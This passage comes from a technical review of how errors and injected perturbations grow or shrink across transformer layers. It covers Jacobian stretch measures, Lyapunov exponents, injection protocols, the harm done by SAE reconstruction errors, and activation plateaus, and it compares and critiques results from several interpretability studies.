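For a text of 16 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, M_l has 4.3 billion entries. Automatic differentiation can multiply M_l by a vector without building the full matrix. A Jacobian-vector product takes a direction v and returns M_l v, and a vector-Jacobian product takes a vector w and returns M_lᵀ w, where M_lᵀ is the transpose of M_l. Each product takes about as much compute as running the layer a few times.

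1. Run the model on a real text and save the residual stream that enters each layer, for all tokens.
2. Call each layer as a function of the saved stream, and check that chaining the calls reproduces the model's own activations.
3. If the error is known, for example from a quantized copy of the model, compute one Jacobian-vector product along it to get the gain g_l.
4. To find the largest stretch, start from a random unit vector v, compute M_lᵀ M_l v, rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. This is power iteration. It turns v towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and ‖M_l v‖ approaches the largest singular value, σ_l.
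5. To find the average stretch, draw random unit vectors, compute one Jacobian-vector product for each, and take the root mean square of the resulting lengths.
6. Treat several layers, or the whole stack, as one function and repeat.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the largest stretch this way with 10 rounds of power iteration, and Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds for attention. Using too few rounds underestimates the stretch. For example, if the input has 16 tokens of 512 coordinates each and the layer stretches one direction 10% more than all the others, v has hardly turned towards that direction after 10 rounds, and the estimate is about 9% too low. Fifty rounds are enough to find the direction. If the layer stretches it twice as much as the others, 10 rounds are enough.

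### Largest stretch, average stretch and retention

Suppose a layer turns an error u of length 1 into 0.7u + 0.9v, where v is a unit vector orthogonal to u. The outgoing error has length √(0.49 + 0.81) ≈ 1.14, so the error grew, because the layer removed 0.3 along u but added 0.9 along v. Retention is only 0.7, since it measures the projection onto u and leaves out the part along v. Used alone, it would suggest that the layer had removed 30% of the error.

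The other readings also depend on what the layer does to v. If it leaves v unchanged and we consider only errors in the plane of u and v, the largest stretch is 1.44, for an error that points between u and v, and the average stretch is 1.07. The same layer therefore gives 1.44, 1.14, 1.07 or 0.7, depending on the reading.

With thousands of dimensions, these measures can differ much more. If a layer stretches one of 4,096 directions tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged, the largest stretch is 10 and the root-mean-square average is about 1.01. The largest stretch matters for a guarantee against the worst error, while the average is the better guide for noise with no preferred direction. Retention shows whether a deliberate edit is still present in its original form. None of these measures replaces the gain of the actual error when that is available.

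Jaca and colleagues report the mean of the squared stretch without taking the square root, so a value of 1.44 in their results corresponds to a typical stretch by a factor of 1.2.

### Growth across several layers

Multiplying the layers' measured maxima overstates growth for the same reason as multiplying Lipschitz constants, because successive layers may stretch errors in different directions. Suppose one layer triples errors along x, the next triples errors along y, perpendicular to x, and each leaves the rest of the error unchanged. The product of the maxima is 9, but no error grows more than threefold.

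The same thing can happen when all the layers are identical. The table repeats the layer from the example above.

| Identical layers | Retention of u | Length of the error that began as u | Largest stretch | Product of per-layer maxima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 37 |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 52,000 |

Each layer removes 30% of the error remaining along u and adds a contribution along v, which later layers leave unchanged. The sum of these contributions approaches 3. After ten layers, almost none of the error lies in its original direction, but it is nearly three times as long. The product of maxima applies a stretch of 1.44 to the whole error at every layer, although most of the error soon lies along v.

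To compare runs of different lengths, researchers convert the stretch into a rate per layer. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over K layers is

Λ_K = (1/K) · log σ_max(M_(K−1) … M_0)

where σ_max is the largest singular value of the product and the logarithm is natural. An exponent of 0.1 over 32 layers means that the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of e^3.2, or about 25. The product's other singular values give further exponents, and the exponent of one particular error is the average logarithm of its gains.

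In chaos theory, the Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as the number of steps goes to infinity, and a positive limit is one sign of chaos. A transformer has no such limit, because it stops after between 6 and about 100 layers. Each layer also has its own weights, so there is no repeated map to run for longer. In the table, the exponent is 0.36 over one layer, 0.11 over ten and 0.04 over thirty, and it would go to zero if the layers continued. An error can therefore level off even when the exponent over a short stack is positive.

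Long runs don't always show whether the dynamics are chaotic either. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) simulates an idealized attention model for up to a million layers. In two of its runs the exponent was positive even though the perturbation had shrunk back to the limit of floating-point precision, and the paper does not classify those runs as chaotic on the exponent alone.

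### What training changes

For a network with random weights, theory can predict the average stretch without any measurement. In a wide, fully connected network without residual connections, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small error by about

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′²]

where σ_w² is the variance of the weights, scaled by the layer's width, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. With ReLU, whose slope is 0 or 1 about equally often, χ equals 1 when σ_w² is 2. As Farid recounts, Poole and colleagues found in 2016 that errors die out with depth when χ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, and later work found that very deep networks are trainable only near the boundary. Another line of work aims for dynamical isometry, in which all singular values of the whole network's Jacobian are close to 1.

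*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that the layer Jacobians of trained GPT-2 models are 5 to 12 times less orthogonal than at initialization. (An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector.) In GPT-2 small, the measured departure from orthogonality rises from 0.025 at initialization to 0.297 after training. The theory of random weights is therefore only a baseline for trained models, which still need to be measured directly.

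Farid measured the change over training in two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12, whose developers published checkpoints from the whole training run. The per-layer measure subtracts the growth of the residual stream:

relative exponent = log σ_l − log(‖h_(l+1)‖ / ‖h_l‖)

A layer's exponent is positive if the layer stretches its most sensitive direction by more than it lengthens the stream. The whole-stack exponent is Λ over all layers, without subtracting the stream's growth. Farid also computed a coherence κ, the logarithm of the whole stack's largest stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest stretch. κ is 1 if each layer's most stretched direction, as it leaves the layer, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

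| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative exponent, mean over layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

At initialization the relative exponent falls with depth, from 1.20 in the first layer to 0.53 in the last in Pythia-70M, and from 1.19 to 0.39 in Pythia-160M. Early in training the deepest layers of Pythia-70M briefly become less sensitive, and the last layer's exponent drops to 0.22 at step 128. Every layer then becomes more sensitive, and the mean exponent was still rising at the last checkpoint. At an exponent of 2.32, a typical layer stretches its most sensitive direction ten times as much as it lengthens the stream, compared with about twice as much before training.

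The whole stack changes far less, and in Pythia-70M its exponent settles within the first 3% of training. The trained Pythia-160M stretches its most sensitive direction about 1,000-fold over 12 layers, but the product of the per-layer maxima, derived from κ, is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

Even 1,000-fold overstates the growth relative to the stream. Farid's figures imply that the stream's norm also grows by a factor in the hundreds over those 12 layers. A perturbation in the most sensitive direction then grows by no more than about tenfold relative to the stream, and the same holds for Pythia-70M. This may correct too much, because the norm covers all tokens together and a massive activation at the first token could account for much of its growth.

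Farid averaged over eight prompts of 16 tokens each, in models with at most 160 million parameters. The results cover only the most sensitive direction, and an ordinary rounding or reconstruction error may not point that way. Farid leaves open whether the pattern holds in larger models and whether κ predicts a model's robustness, and proposes measuring every layer's full spectrum in a model family above a billion parameters.

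### Larger models, and the trouble with averaged Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured alignment in larger models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed M_l in full for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they compared the 64 main output directions of the first with the 64 directions that the second stretches most. The overlap was at or near the value expected for random directions, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Multiplying per-layer maxima should therefore overstate growth in these models too. In OLMo the overlap was already this low before training, so the loss of alignment that Farid saw in Pythia may depend on the model or on the measure.

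The basic alignment measure in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) tests whether the Jacobians of different layers share singular vectors. This doesn't show whether the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next. For example, the identical layers in the table above share all their singular vectors, but the product of maxima is 37 while the true stretch is 3.1.

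Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the matrices of all layers and computed the effective rank of the product, roughly the number of directions that hold most of its squared stretch. In Llama it was 6.7, out of 4,096. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 after. A low effective rank means that growth is concentrated in a few directions, but errors in other directions may persist without shrinking. If a network stretched seven directions 1,000-fold and carried all the others through unchanged, its effective rank would still be about 7. The measure therefore doesn't support their conclusion that only about seven directions survive the passage through Llama.

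Fernando and Guitchounts's most informative test changes the matrices but keeps their eigenvalues. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 1, which suggest no growth, and the growth comes from the 0.9 that links u to v. When they removed the part corresponding to this link from every layer in Llama, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Scaling that part up enlarged the end-to-end matrix by several orders of magnitude. Eigenvalues alone are therefore a poor guide to growth over a few layers, though they matter for whether the next layer cancels an error.

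Two choices limit these results. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on the last token alone. With one token, the attention weight is always 1, so an error can't change the attention pattern or reach other tokens. They also averaged the Jacobians of the 1,000 passages before computing eigenvalues and overlaps, and averaging can badly distort a spectrum. If a layer scales x by 4 and y by 0.25 in one text, and does the reverse in another, the average matrix scales both by about 2.1, which roughly halves the largest stretch and hides the shrinking.

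Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what survives such averaging. The Jacobian lens is an interpretability tool from Anthropic that averages the Jacobians from a given layer to the last one, over many texts and over later token positions, and uses the result to translate an activation into tokens. For any input direction, Ostrow and colleagues split the stretch of the averaged matrix into three factors:

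stretch of the average = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Here a is the average of the individual stretches, so (1/T) log a is an effective exponent over T layers. The factor ρ_τ measures how consistent the response's direction is across successive later tokens, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across texts. Both lie between 0 and 1. If an error triples in every text but comes out with one sign in half of them and the opposite sign in the other half, then a is 3, ρ_c is 0, and the averaged Jacobian shows no response.

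They compared the spectra of individual Jacobians with the spectrum of their average in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, using 768 Jacobians per model from 96 prompts that ranged from Wikipedia to code and recipes. In all four models, the spectrum of the average differed visibly from the individual spectra. These Jacobians run from the middle layer at one token to the last layer at the next token, so they describe how an error at one token spreads to the next and omit the residual path at the token where it began.

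Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory itself only on toy problems. In one, a two-layer transformer learned to track three hidden variables. The theory predicted magnitudes a of 0.82, 1.23 and 1.50 for these variables, and the lens ranked them in that order in every training run. Error growth should therefore be measured by computing singular values or gains separately for each text and then averaging their logarithms.

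*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports low-rank spectra, for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It uses "detached" Jacobians, which hold the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the given text. These Jacobians leave out how an error changes the attention weights or the normalization factor, so their singular values don't measure how much an error grows or shrinks.

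### Attention, MLP, normalization and the residual connection

Jaca and colleagues measured the parts of a layer separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and found qualitatively similar results in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct. The MLP's largest stretch was above 1 in every layer, and its mean squared stretch was above 1 in all but the first few. Both rose towards the last layers. They could predict the mean closely from the sizes of the MLP's weights and internal activations, without computing derivatives. The prediction was off mainly in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens inflated the mean.

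An error changes both the values that attention mixes and the weights it mixes them with. Mixing takes a weighted average, so if the weights stay fixed, no token's error can come out larger than the largest incoming error times the norm of the value and output matrices. Jaca and colleagues found that this norm was above 1 in every layer.

The attention weights had 40% to 80% of their maximum entropy, so the effect through the weights remained active. It would vanish if every token attended to just one other. Measured over the whole text at once, attention's largest stretch was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, the same rate as in the worst-case theory.

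This does not mean that a layer expands errors in the residual stream, because attention and the MLP work on a normalized copy of the stream. If the stream's coordinates have a root mean square of 10 and the learned scale is 1, an error in the stream changes the output of an MLP with a largest stretch of 5 by at most half the error's length. Jaca and colleagues describe normalization as the step that counteracts expansion, but it enlarges most errors where the root mean square is below 1.

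Their abstract gives the residual connection a stabilizing role too, although in their own analysis it is what lets errors persist. Averaged over random directions, the earlier formula for g_l² becomes

1 + (mean squared stretch of J_l) + 2 · (average diagonal entry of J_l)

A layer therefore shrinks random errors on average only if the diagonal of J_l is negative enough.

To see how the parts act together, Jaca and colleagues perturbed a single token slightly and followed the perturbation through the layers. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle ones and shrank in the last ones. They measured its length without dividing by the length of the residual stream, so growth of the stream can't explain the late decline. They suggest that the next-token prediction is becoming fixed at that point, but they did not test this. Late blocks that remove massive activations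 could also contribute, if the perturbation had changed those activations.

The "chaos" in the paper's title refers to divergence in the generated text, not across layers. In about 90% of cases, two slightly different starting points produced identical tokens at first, and the runs separated quickly once a single token differed. This is evidence of sensitivity from one token to the next and is compatible with errors shrinking in the last layers of every forward pass.

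The finite perturbation also tests the linear approximation behind every number in this section. In the level middle part, the perturbation's length was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007; a linear response would give 1. With the smallest perturbations, 16-bit arithmetic kept the length from falling below about 0.0005, so such tests need 32-bit precision. Low-bit weights and sparse reconstructions can cause errors of 10% of the stream or more. An error that large may cross the boundary of a stable region, where the Jacobian peaks, and the Jacobian at the original activation then no longer predicts the response.

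## Injecting a perturbation and following it to the output

In an injection experiment, the researcher runs a model twice on the same text, once as normal and once with a known vector added to the residual stream at one layer, and compares the two runs layer by layer, up to the next-token probabilities. The method uses no linear approximation, so it also works for errors too large for a Jacobian to predict. But the result depends on the settings, most of all on the direction of the injected vector.

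### Layer, token and size

In a 32-layer model, an error injected at layer 2 passes through almost the whole model, while one injected at layer 30 may change little simply because only a layer or two remain to respond to it.

Injecting perturbations at several layers in one run makes it hard to separate their growth from their sum. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, rotated the activations of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, by a distance of 5 at each of layers 8 to 15 and found a difference of 123.8 at the last layer. They describe this as 24.8-fold amplification, but eight independent errors of length 5 would add up to about 14 with no growth. Growth is easier to measure after the last injection, where the difference rose from 35.9 to 123.8 over eight layers, or about 17% a layer.

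The choice of token matters because attention carries errors forward to later tokens. A researcher who perturbs only one token therefore has to look at later tokens too. If every token is perturbed, the effect of the error at a given token mixes with the effects arriving from all earlier ones. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences in a list and trained a linear classifier to identify that sentence from the activation at a later token, which had received no injection. Even in networks with random weights, the classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% without an injection.

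The simplest way to set the size of an injection is to fix the vector's length, but the stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of length 5 is a larger disturbance at layer 0 than at layer 20. Rubin and colleagues instead scaled the vector to the median norm of the stream at the injection layer, though they warn that vectors of equal relative size may not be equally disruptive. When the vectors were four times as long as the typical activation, OLMo 3 32B could name the altered sentence in 89.6% of trials with injections at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6.

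The remaining option is to measure the injection's size in standard deviations of the model's own activations along the injected direction, as in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 5 along one direction and 0.05 along another. An injection of length 5 is one standard deviation along the first, which is typical, but 100 along the second. This unit suits deliberate edits. For a quantization or reconstruction error, whose length is already known, it is better to keep that length and give the standard deviations alongside.

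An injection can also either change the activation's norm or preserve it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, preserve it by rotating the activation a through an angle α towards a direction d:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d_⊥

where d_⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a, rescaled to length 1. For the attention or MLP part that comes next, this is less different from adding a vector than it looks. With RMSNorm, adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the stream has the same effect on the normalized copy as rotating by 26.6 degrees. The raw streams do differ, because the added vector leaves the stream 12% longer, and later writes then turn it less.

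### Reading the output

The usual measure at the output is the KL divergence, the sum of p · log(p/p̂) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's original next-token probability and p̂ is its altered one. When the changes to the logits are small, the KL divergence grows with their square, so doubling them roughly quadruples the divergence. The change in loss is a cruder measure because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

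The ranking of two perturbations by harm can depend on how the output is measured. Vardhan and Teja compared rotating an activation with rescaling it by the same distance. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling by only 0.009, as expected, since normalization removes a pure change of length before the next part of the model. But on a test of subject-verb agreement at a distance of 5, rescaling cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%. They found a different pattern in models with RMSNorm, so neither ranking is general.

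Measures based on the model's answers also need controls. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it had noticed an injection. An injection of length 5 at layer 0 raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19. The increase was 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so the shift toward "YES" had nothing to do with the question asked.

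Conversely, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that an error has died out. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), adding random vectors with the same norm as the concept vectors did not make three models report an altered position more often than in clean runs, over 180,000 trials per model. Rubin and colleagues' classifier, however, could recover random directions from later activations even in untrained networks. The two experiments used different models and strengths, so they don't conflict, but an error can evidently persist in the residual stream without affecting a particular kind of answer.

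### Direction

The easiest direction to generate is an isotropic one, with each coordinate drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Isotropic noise ignores the fact that real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in directions that have no first-order effect on the output. The part that does affect the output is therefore about 24% to 37% as long as the whole perturbation, which makes isotropic noise a mild test.

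The alternatives try to point where activations actually vary.

| Direction | How to construct it | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic random | Draw every coordinate independently | Most of its length may have little effect |
| Covariance-matched random | Subtract two random points drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations | Real activations may form clusters that a normal distribution misses |
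| Difference between two real activations | Subtract activations from two other texts | Removes features as well as adding them |
| Towards another activation | Subtract the original activation from a target | Also removes the original activation |
| SAE feature | Take one of the SAE's learned directions | Depends on how the SAE was trained |
| SAE reconstruction error | Subtract the original activation from its reconstruction | Differs for every token |

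The fourth row caused trouble in early experiments because moving from one activation towards another adds the target but also removes part of the original. If the two have equal length and a cosine of c, the direction of movement has a cosine of √((1 − c)/2) with the negative of the original. At c = 0.42 this is 0.54, so each step of length 1 reduces the component along the original by 0.54. These experiments therefore partly measure what happens when the model loses information about its own text.

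The effect of a perturbation also depends on its sign. Lindsey reported in 2024 that removing an active SAE feature hurts a model's performance much more than doubling it. The two edits have the same length and point in opposite directions, so in a linear model their effects would be equal and opposite.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

The choice of perturbation direction at least mostly settled a dispute about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction disturbed the output far more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The experiment altered one layer at a time and used 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128. In the residual stream, reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as random points. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio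 was only 0.9 to 1.7.

When Gurnee altered a single token, the KL at that token was still more than twice as high with an SAE error as with a random one, so the gap is not explained only by SAE errors at different tokens reinforcing each other while random ones do not. The effect varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random errors, and many others were far worse. Where KL grows with the square of the error, the overall ratios mean that an isotropic error would need to be about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as an SAE error to do the same damage.

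In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with better baselines. They also used GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens, and altered every position. They substituted errors at their natural length, and also varied the perturbation's length along each direction from 0 to 101 at layer 6, where two real activations are 81.6 apart on average. They tested isotropic noise, directions from the original activation towards a real or a covariance-matched random activation, and differences between two such activations, neither of which is the original.

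Isotropic noise again did much less damage than the SAE reconstruction. The covariance-matched differences did about as much damage as the reconstruction, and at layer 6 the two gave nearly the same KL at every SAE sparsity level tested. Most of the anomaly had come from using isotropic noise, a mild perturbation, as the baseline. At other layers the reconstruction was sometimes more harmful than the covariance-matched differences and sometimes less, and the reason is still unclear.

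Even with this correction, a typical SAE error does about as much damage as an equally long step along the difference between two unrelated texts. The errors are also structured, so they could line up when SAEs replace many layers at once. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm.

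In earlier experiments, steps towards a real activation affected the output more than steps towards a covariance-matched random one, which seemed to show that the model responds specially to real features. With Lee and Heimersheim's baselines, in which neither direction includes the original activation, the gap almost disappeared. Daniel (2024), the longer write-up of the experiments, also measures the distance between the two runs at layer 11, which for small errors grows in proportion to the length of the injected error. For injections at layer 2, removing the original activation clearly changed KL but hardly changed this distance.

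Individual SAE features had more effect than isotropic noise in every SAE tested, but not always more than covariance-matched differences. Features from SAEs that use fewer features at a time had larger effects, possibly because they lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. Errors from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, barely changed the output up to a length of about 50 but changed it sharply beyond that.

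### Synthetic activations and mixtures of features

If SAE features are the building blocks of activations, a suitable combination of them should make a realistic artificial activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), using layer 1 of GPT-2 small at the last token of ten-token prompts. They moved each activation towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded where the distance at the final layer rose most steeply.

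| Target | Average step of steepest rise | Length at that step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real activation | 41.1 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, matched mainly for feature angles | 43.5 | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, matched for sparsity only | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched random point | 52.5 | 26.2 |

Both synthetic targets replace the active features of a real activation with others at the same strengths. The simpler one picks features that are active about as often as the originals. The better one picks only the strongest feature this way, and chooses the others so that their angles to it match the angles in the original. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are more than arbitrary collections of features.

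The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. All four directions subtract the starting activation, which is the problem Lee and Heimersheim identified. The better method also chooses its strongest feature to have a cosine of about 0.42 with the original's strongest feature, matching the average cosine between two real activations. Its synthetic activations may therefore resemble real ones partly because moving towards them removes a similar amount of the original. The simpler synthetic targets also lay further from the starting point, and adjusting the step size for distance narrowed the gap between the two methods. In a separate test that didn't depend on moving towards them, the synthetic activations were less resistant to small perturbations than real ones.

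Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked more narrowly whether a model responds more to a candidate feature than to a mixture of two. They obtained "contrastive" directions by averaging activation differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and control directions by averaging differences between randomly paired texts. In Gemma-2-9B, they rotated activations at layer 2 towards pairs of directions and fitted an exponent p to the rotation needed to reach a given response near the output. At p = 2, a mixture requires the same rotation as either direction alone, and above 2 it requires a larger one.

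The average exponent was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.28 for SAE features, compared with 2.05 for the random-pair control and 2.03 for isotropic directions. The contrastive result held in five other models. It also held with vector addition instead of rotation, and with KL instead of distance as the measure. The effect is small, though. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture has to go only about 6% further than a single direction of the same sensitivity. Because the method first adjusts for each direction's sensitivity, the exponent doesn't measure how much harm an error along that direction does.

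### Following the difference through the layers

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, followed small perturbations through Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL. The input was a sequence of 64 random tokens, repeated once. Luick shrank the starting vector of one token by a few percent and measured the resulting change at every token after every attention and MLP block.

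For changes below about 10%, the length of the difference between the two runs was proportional to the size of the change, while 1 minus their cosine grew with the square of that size. A cosine therefore makes small errors look even smaller. In Gemma, Luick also tracked the position just before the perturbed token's second appearance, where a model that detects the repetition should predict that token. The difference there grew gradually, with jumps from attention in layers 6 and 22 and a sharp rise from the MLPs in the last two layers. It had to start at or near zero because the injection was at another token, so its growth measures how the error spreads and can't be used as a per-layer gain. The inputs were also random tokens, which are unlike ordinary text.

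Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) replaced the activation at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with points from a grid and tracked the activations through the next 12 attention and MLP sublayers. The activations moved back towards their original trajectory after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after replacements at layers 0 and 31.

Fernando and Guitchounts chose the grid points and observed the return in a plane of two principal components, out of 4,096 dimensions. Each replacement also set the activation's components outside that plane to an average over many texts and layers, which erases most of the information the token had carried. A return within the plane does not show whether that information came back. The researchers caution that such large changes may not show how the model responds to subtler ones.

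Hahami and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network "actively attenuates" perturbations. After injecting a concept vector into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the cosine similarity between the altered and original residual streams returned towards 1, and that the projection of their difference onto the injected vector decayed exponentially. They use this attenuation to explain why the model could locate early injections but not late ones.

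Attenuation can't be the whole explanation, because an early injection passes through more of the layers that supposedly weaken it. Their injections also had the same absolute length at every layer, so the late ones were probably smaller relative to the stream. Their own measurements also show the effect of an early injection growing in the last token's stream. When they injected at layer 2 and decoded the model's answer from that stream at successive layers, the correct sentence out of five ranked first 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

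### Why rising cosine and falling projection do not show recovery

Neither measure gives the length of the perturbation. For example, an injected vector could start at right angles to the stream, and the difference could stay at right angles to it while the stream grows tenfold.

| | At injection | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the stream | 10 | 100 |
| Length of the perturbation | 5 | 10 |
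| Cosine between the two runs | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| Projection on the injected direction | 5 | 0.5 |
| Relative error | 50% | 10% |

The perturbation has doubled in length, but the cosine has risen and the projection, which measures retention rather than length, has fallen by 90%. The relative error has fallen only because the stream grew.

A cosine close to 1 also leaves room for a sizeable error. If c is the cosine between the two runs and q is the altered stream's norm divided by the original's, then

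relative error = √(1 + q² − 2qc)

With equal norms, a cosine of 0.99 still means a relative error of 14%. Hahami and colleagues tracked both c and q, so we would need only the original norm at each layer to convert their data to absolute lengths and test the claim.

A steering vector can still affect a model's output after the shift it causes has changed direction. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to be added to the residual stream to improve the model's mathematics. The shift caused by an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, so its projection onto them was close to zero. However, the shift kept a common direction across tokens, with a cosine above 0.3 to the average shift at every layer, and most of the vectors still improved the model's accuracy.

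The same caution applies to *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise in steps. The paper uses a probe, a small model trained to estimate progress through these steps from an activation. After a perturbation at layer 6, the probe's readings were almost normal in the last layers, except when the perturbation was extreme. This result shows only that one number computed from each activation nearly recovered. The rest of the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed activations could be any size.

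Experiments that measure the length of the difference give mixed results. In Pythia-410M, the difference kept growing after the last injection, while Jaca and colleagues saw it shrink in the final layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B may recover, but the cosine and projection aren't enough to establish that it does.

### A minimal protocol

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds ten random directions to the activation, one at a time, each scaled to 1% of the activation's length. It divides each change in the logits by the length of the added vector and averages the results. This takes little compute, but isotropic directions understate the effect of realistic errors. Dividing by absolute length also makes layers where the residual stream has a large norm look less sensitive. Multiplying by that norm would correct this. A few more steps would make the test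 fuller and let other researchers compare its results with their own.

1. Take at least a hundred ordinary texts, run the model in 32-bit precision, and save the clean residual stream at every layer. Check that an injection of length zero changes nothing.
2. Inject once per run, at an early, a middle or a late layer, and at a single token other than the first. If the real error affects every token, repeat the test with all of them altered.
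3. Use three directions at equal length: isotropic noise, the difference between two real activations from other texts at the same layer, and the actual error of interest. Test both signs of each.
4. Inject at 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the token's stream norm, and at the natural length of the actual error. Add the vector without restoring the norm, and repeat one setting with the norm restored.
5. At every later layer, record ‖δ_l‖, ‖h_l‖, δ_l · h_l and the projection of δ_l on the injected direction. Together these give the gain, relative error, cosine and retention. Record later tokens separately from the injected one.
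6. At the output, record the KL divergence from the original probabilities to the altered ones, at the injected token and at several later tokens.
7. Publish the median and the spread over texts for each layer, direction and size, along with the model version and the exact point of injection.

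## Stable regions, where small perturbations are absorbed

A model's output often barely changes until an injected error reaches a certain length, and then it changes abruptly. A stable region is a region of activation space within which moving the activation barely changes the output. Researchers call the flat part of the response curve, which plots output change against error length, an activation plateau. Lengthening an error slightly can change the model's prediction if the longer error carries the activation across the region's boundary.

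### The interpolation test

The usual test for stable regions blends two real activations.

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in".
2. Run the model on both and save the last token's residual stream after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with the blend A + α(B − A). Repeat this for about 50 values of α between 0 and 1.
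4. For each blend, record d(α), the distance at the last layer between this run and the clean run of the first prompt.
5. Plot d(α)/d(1) against α.

The two prompts share every earlier token, so the run with α = 1 exactly matches the run on the second prompt. If all the later layers were linear, the plot would be a straight line with slope 1. If A and B lie in different stable regions, the curve is flat at both ends with a steep jump in between.

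The plot can start flat even if the error does not shrink, because it shows distances relative to d(1). Suppose A and B are 10 apart, and the model stretches the middle tenth of the path between them 20-fold while leaving the rest unchanged. The path is then 29 long. An error that covers the first tenth of the path still has length 1, but on the plot it falls from 10% to 3.4%. To distinguish this from damping, we need to measure the error's absolute length.

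### Real and random activations in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, compared real activations from early in the 12-layer GPT-2 small, taken at the last token of ten-token web texts, with covariance-matched random vectors. They moved both in random directions and measured the KL divergence at the output.

Rotating a real activation without changing its length barely affected the KL divergence until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A 40-degree rotation moves an activation by 68% of its length, so the model tolerated a large error. When the rotation started from a random point instead, the KL divergence rose immediately.

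The random starting points are an important control. KL divergence grows with the square of small logit changes, so it looks flat near zero from any starting point. That would flatten both curves, so it can't explain the difference between them. Heimersheim and Mendel did allow for the trivial explanation that GPT-2 may behave oddly on activations that no text produces.

They also reported that steps towards real activations affect the output more than steps towards random ones, but the baselines of Lee and Heimersheim later undermined this result, as Heimersheim acknowledged in September 2024. The plateau result doesn't rely on that comparison, because there they varied the starting point and kept the kind of direction the same.

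### Model size, training and meaning

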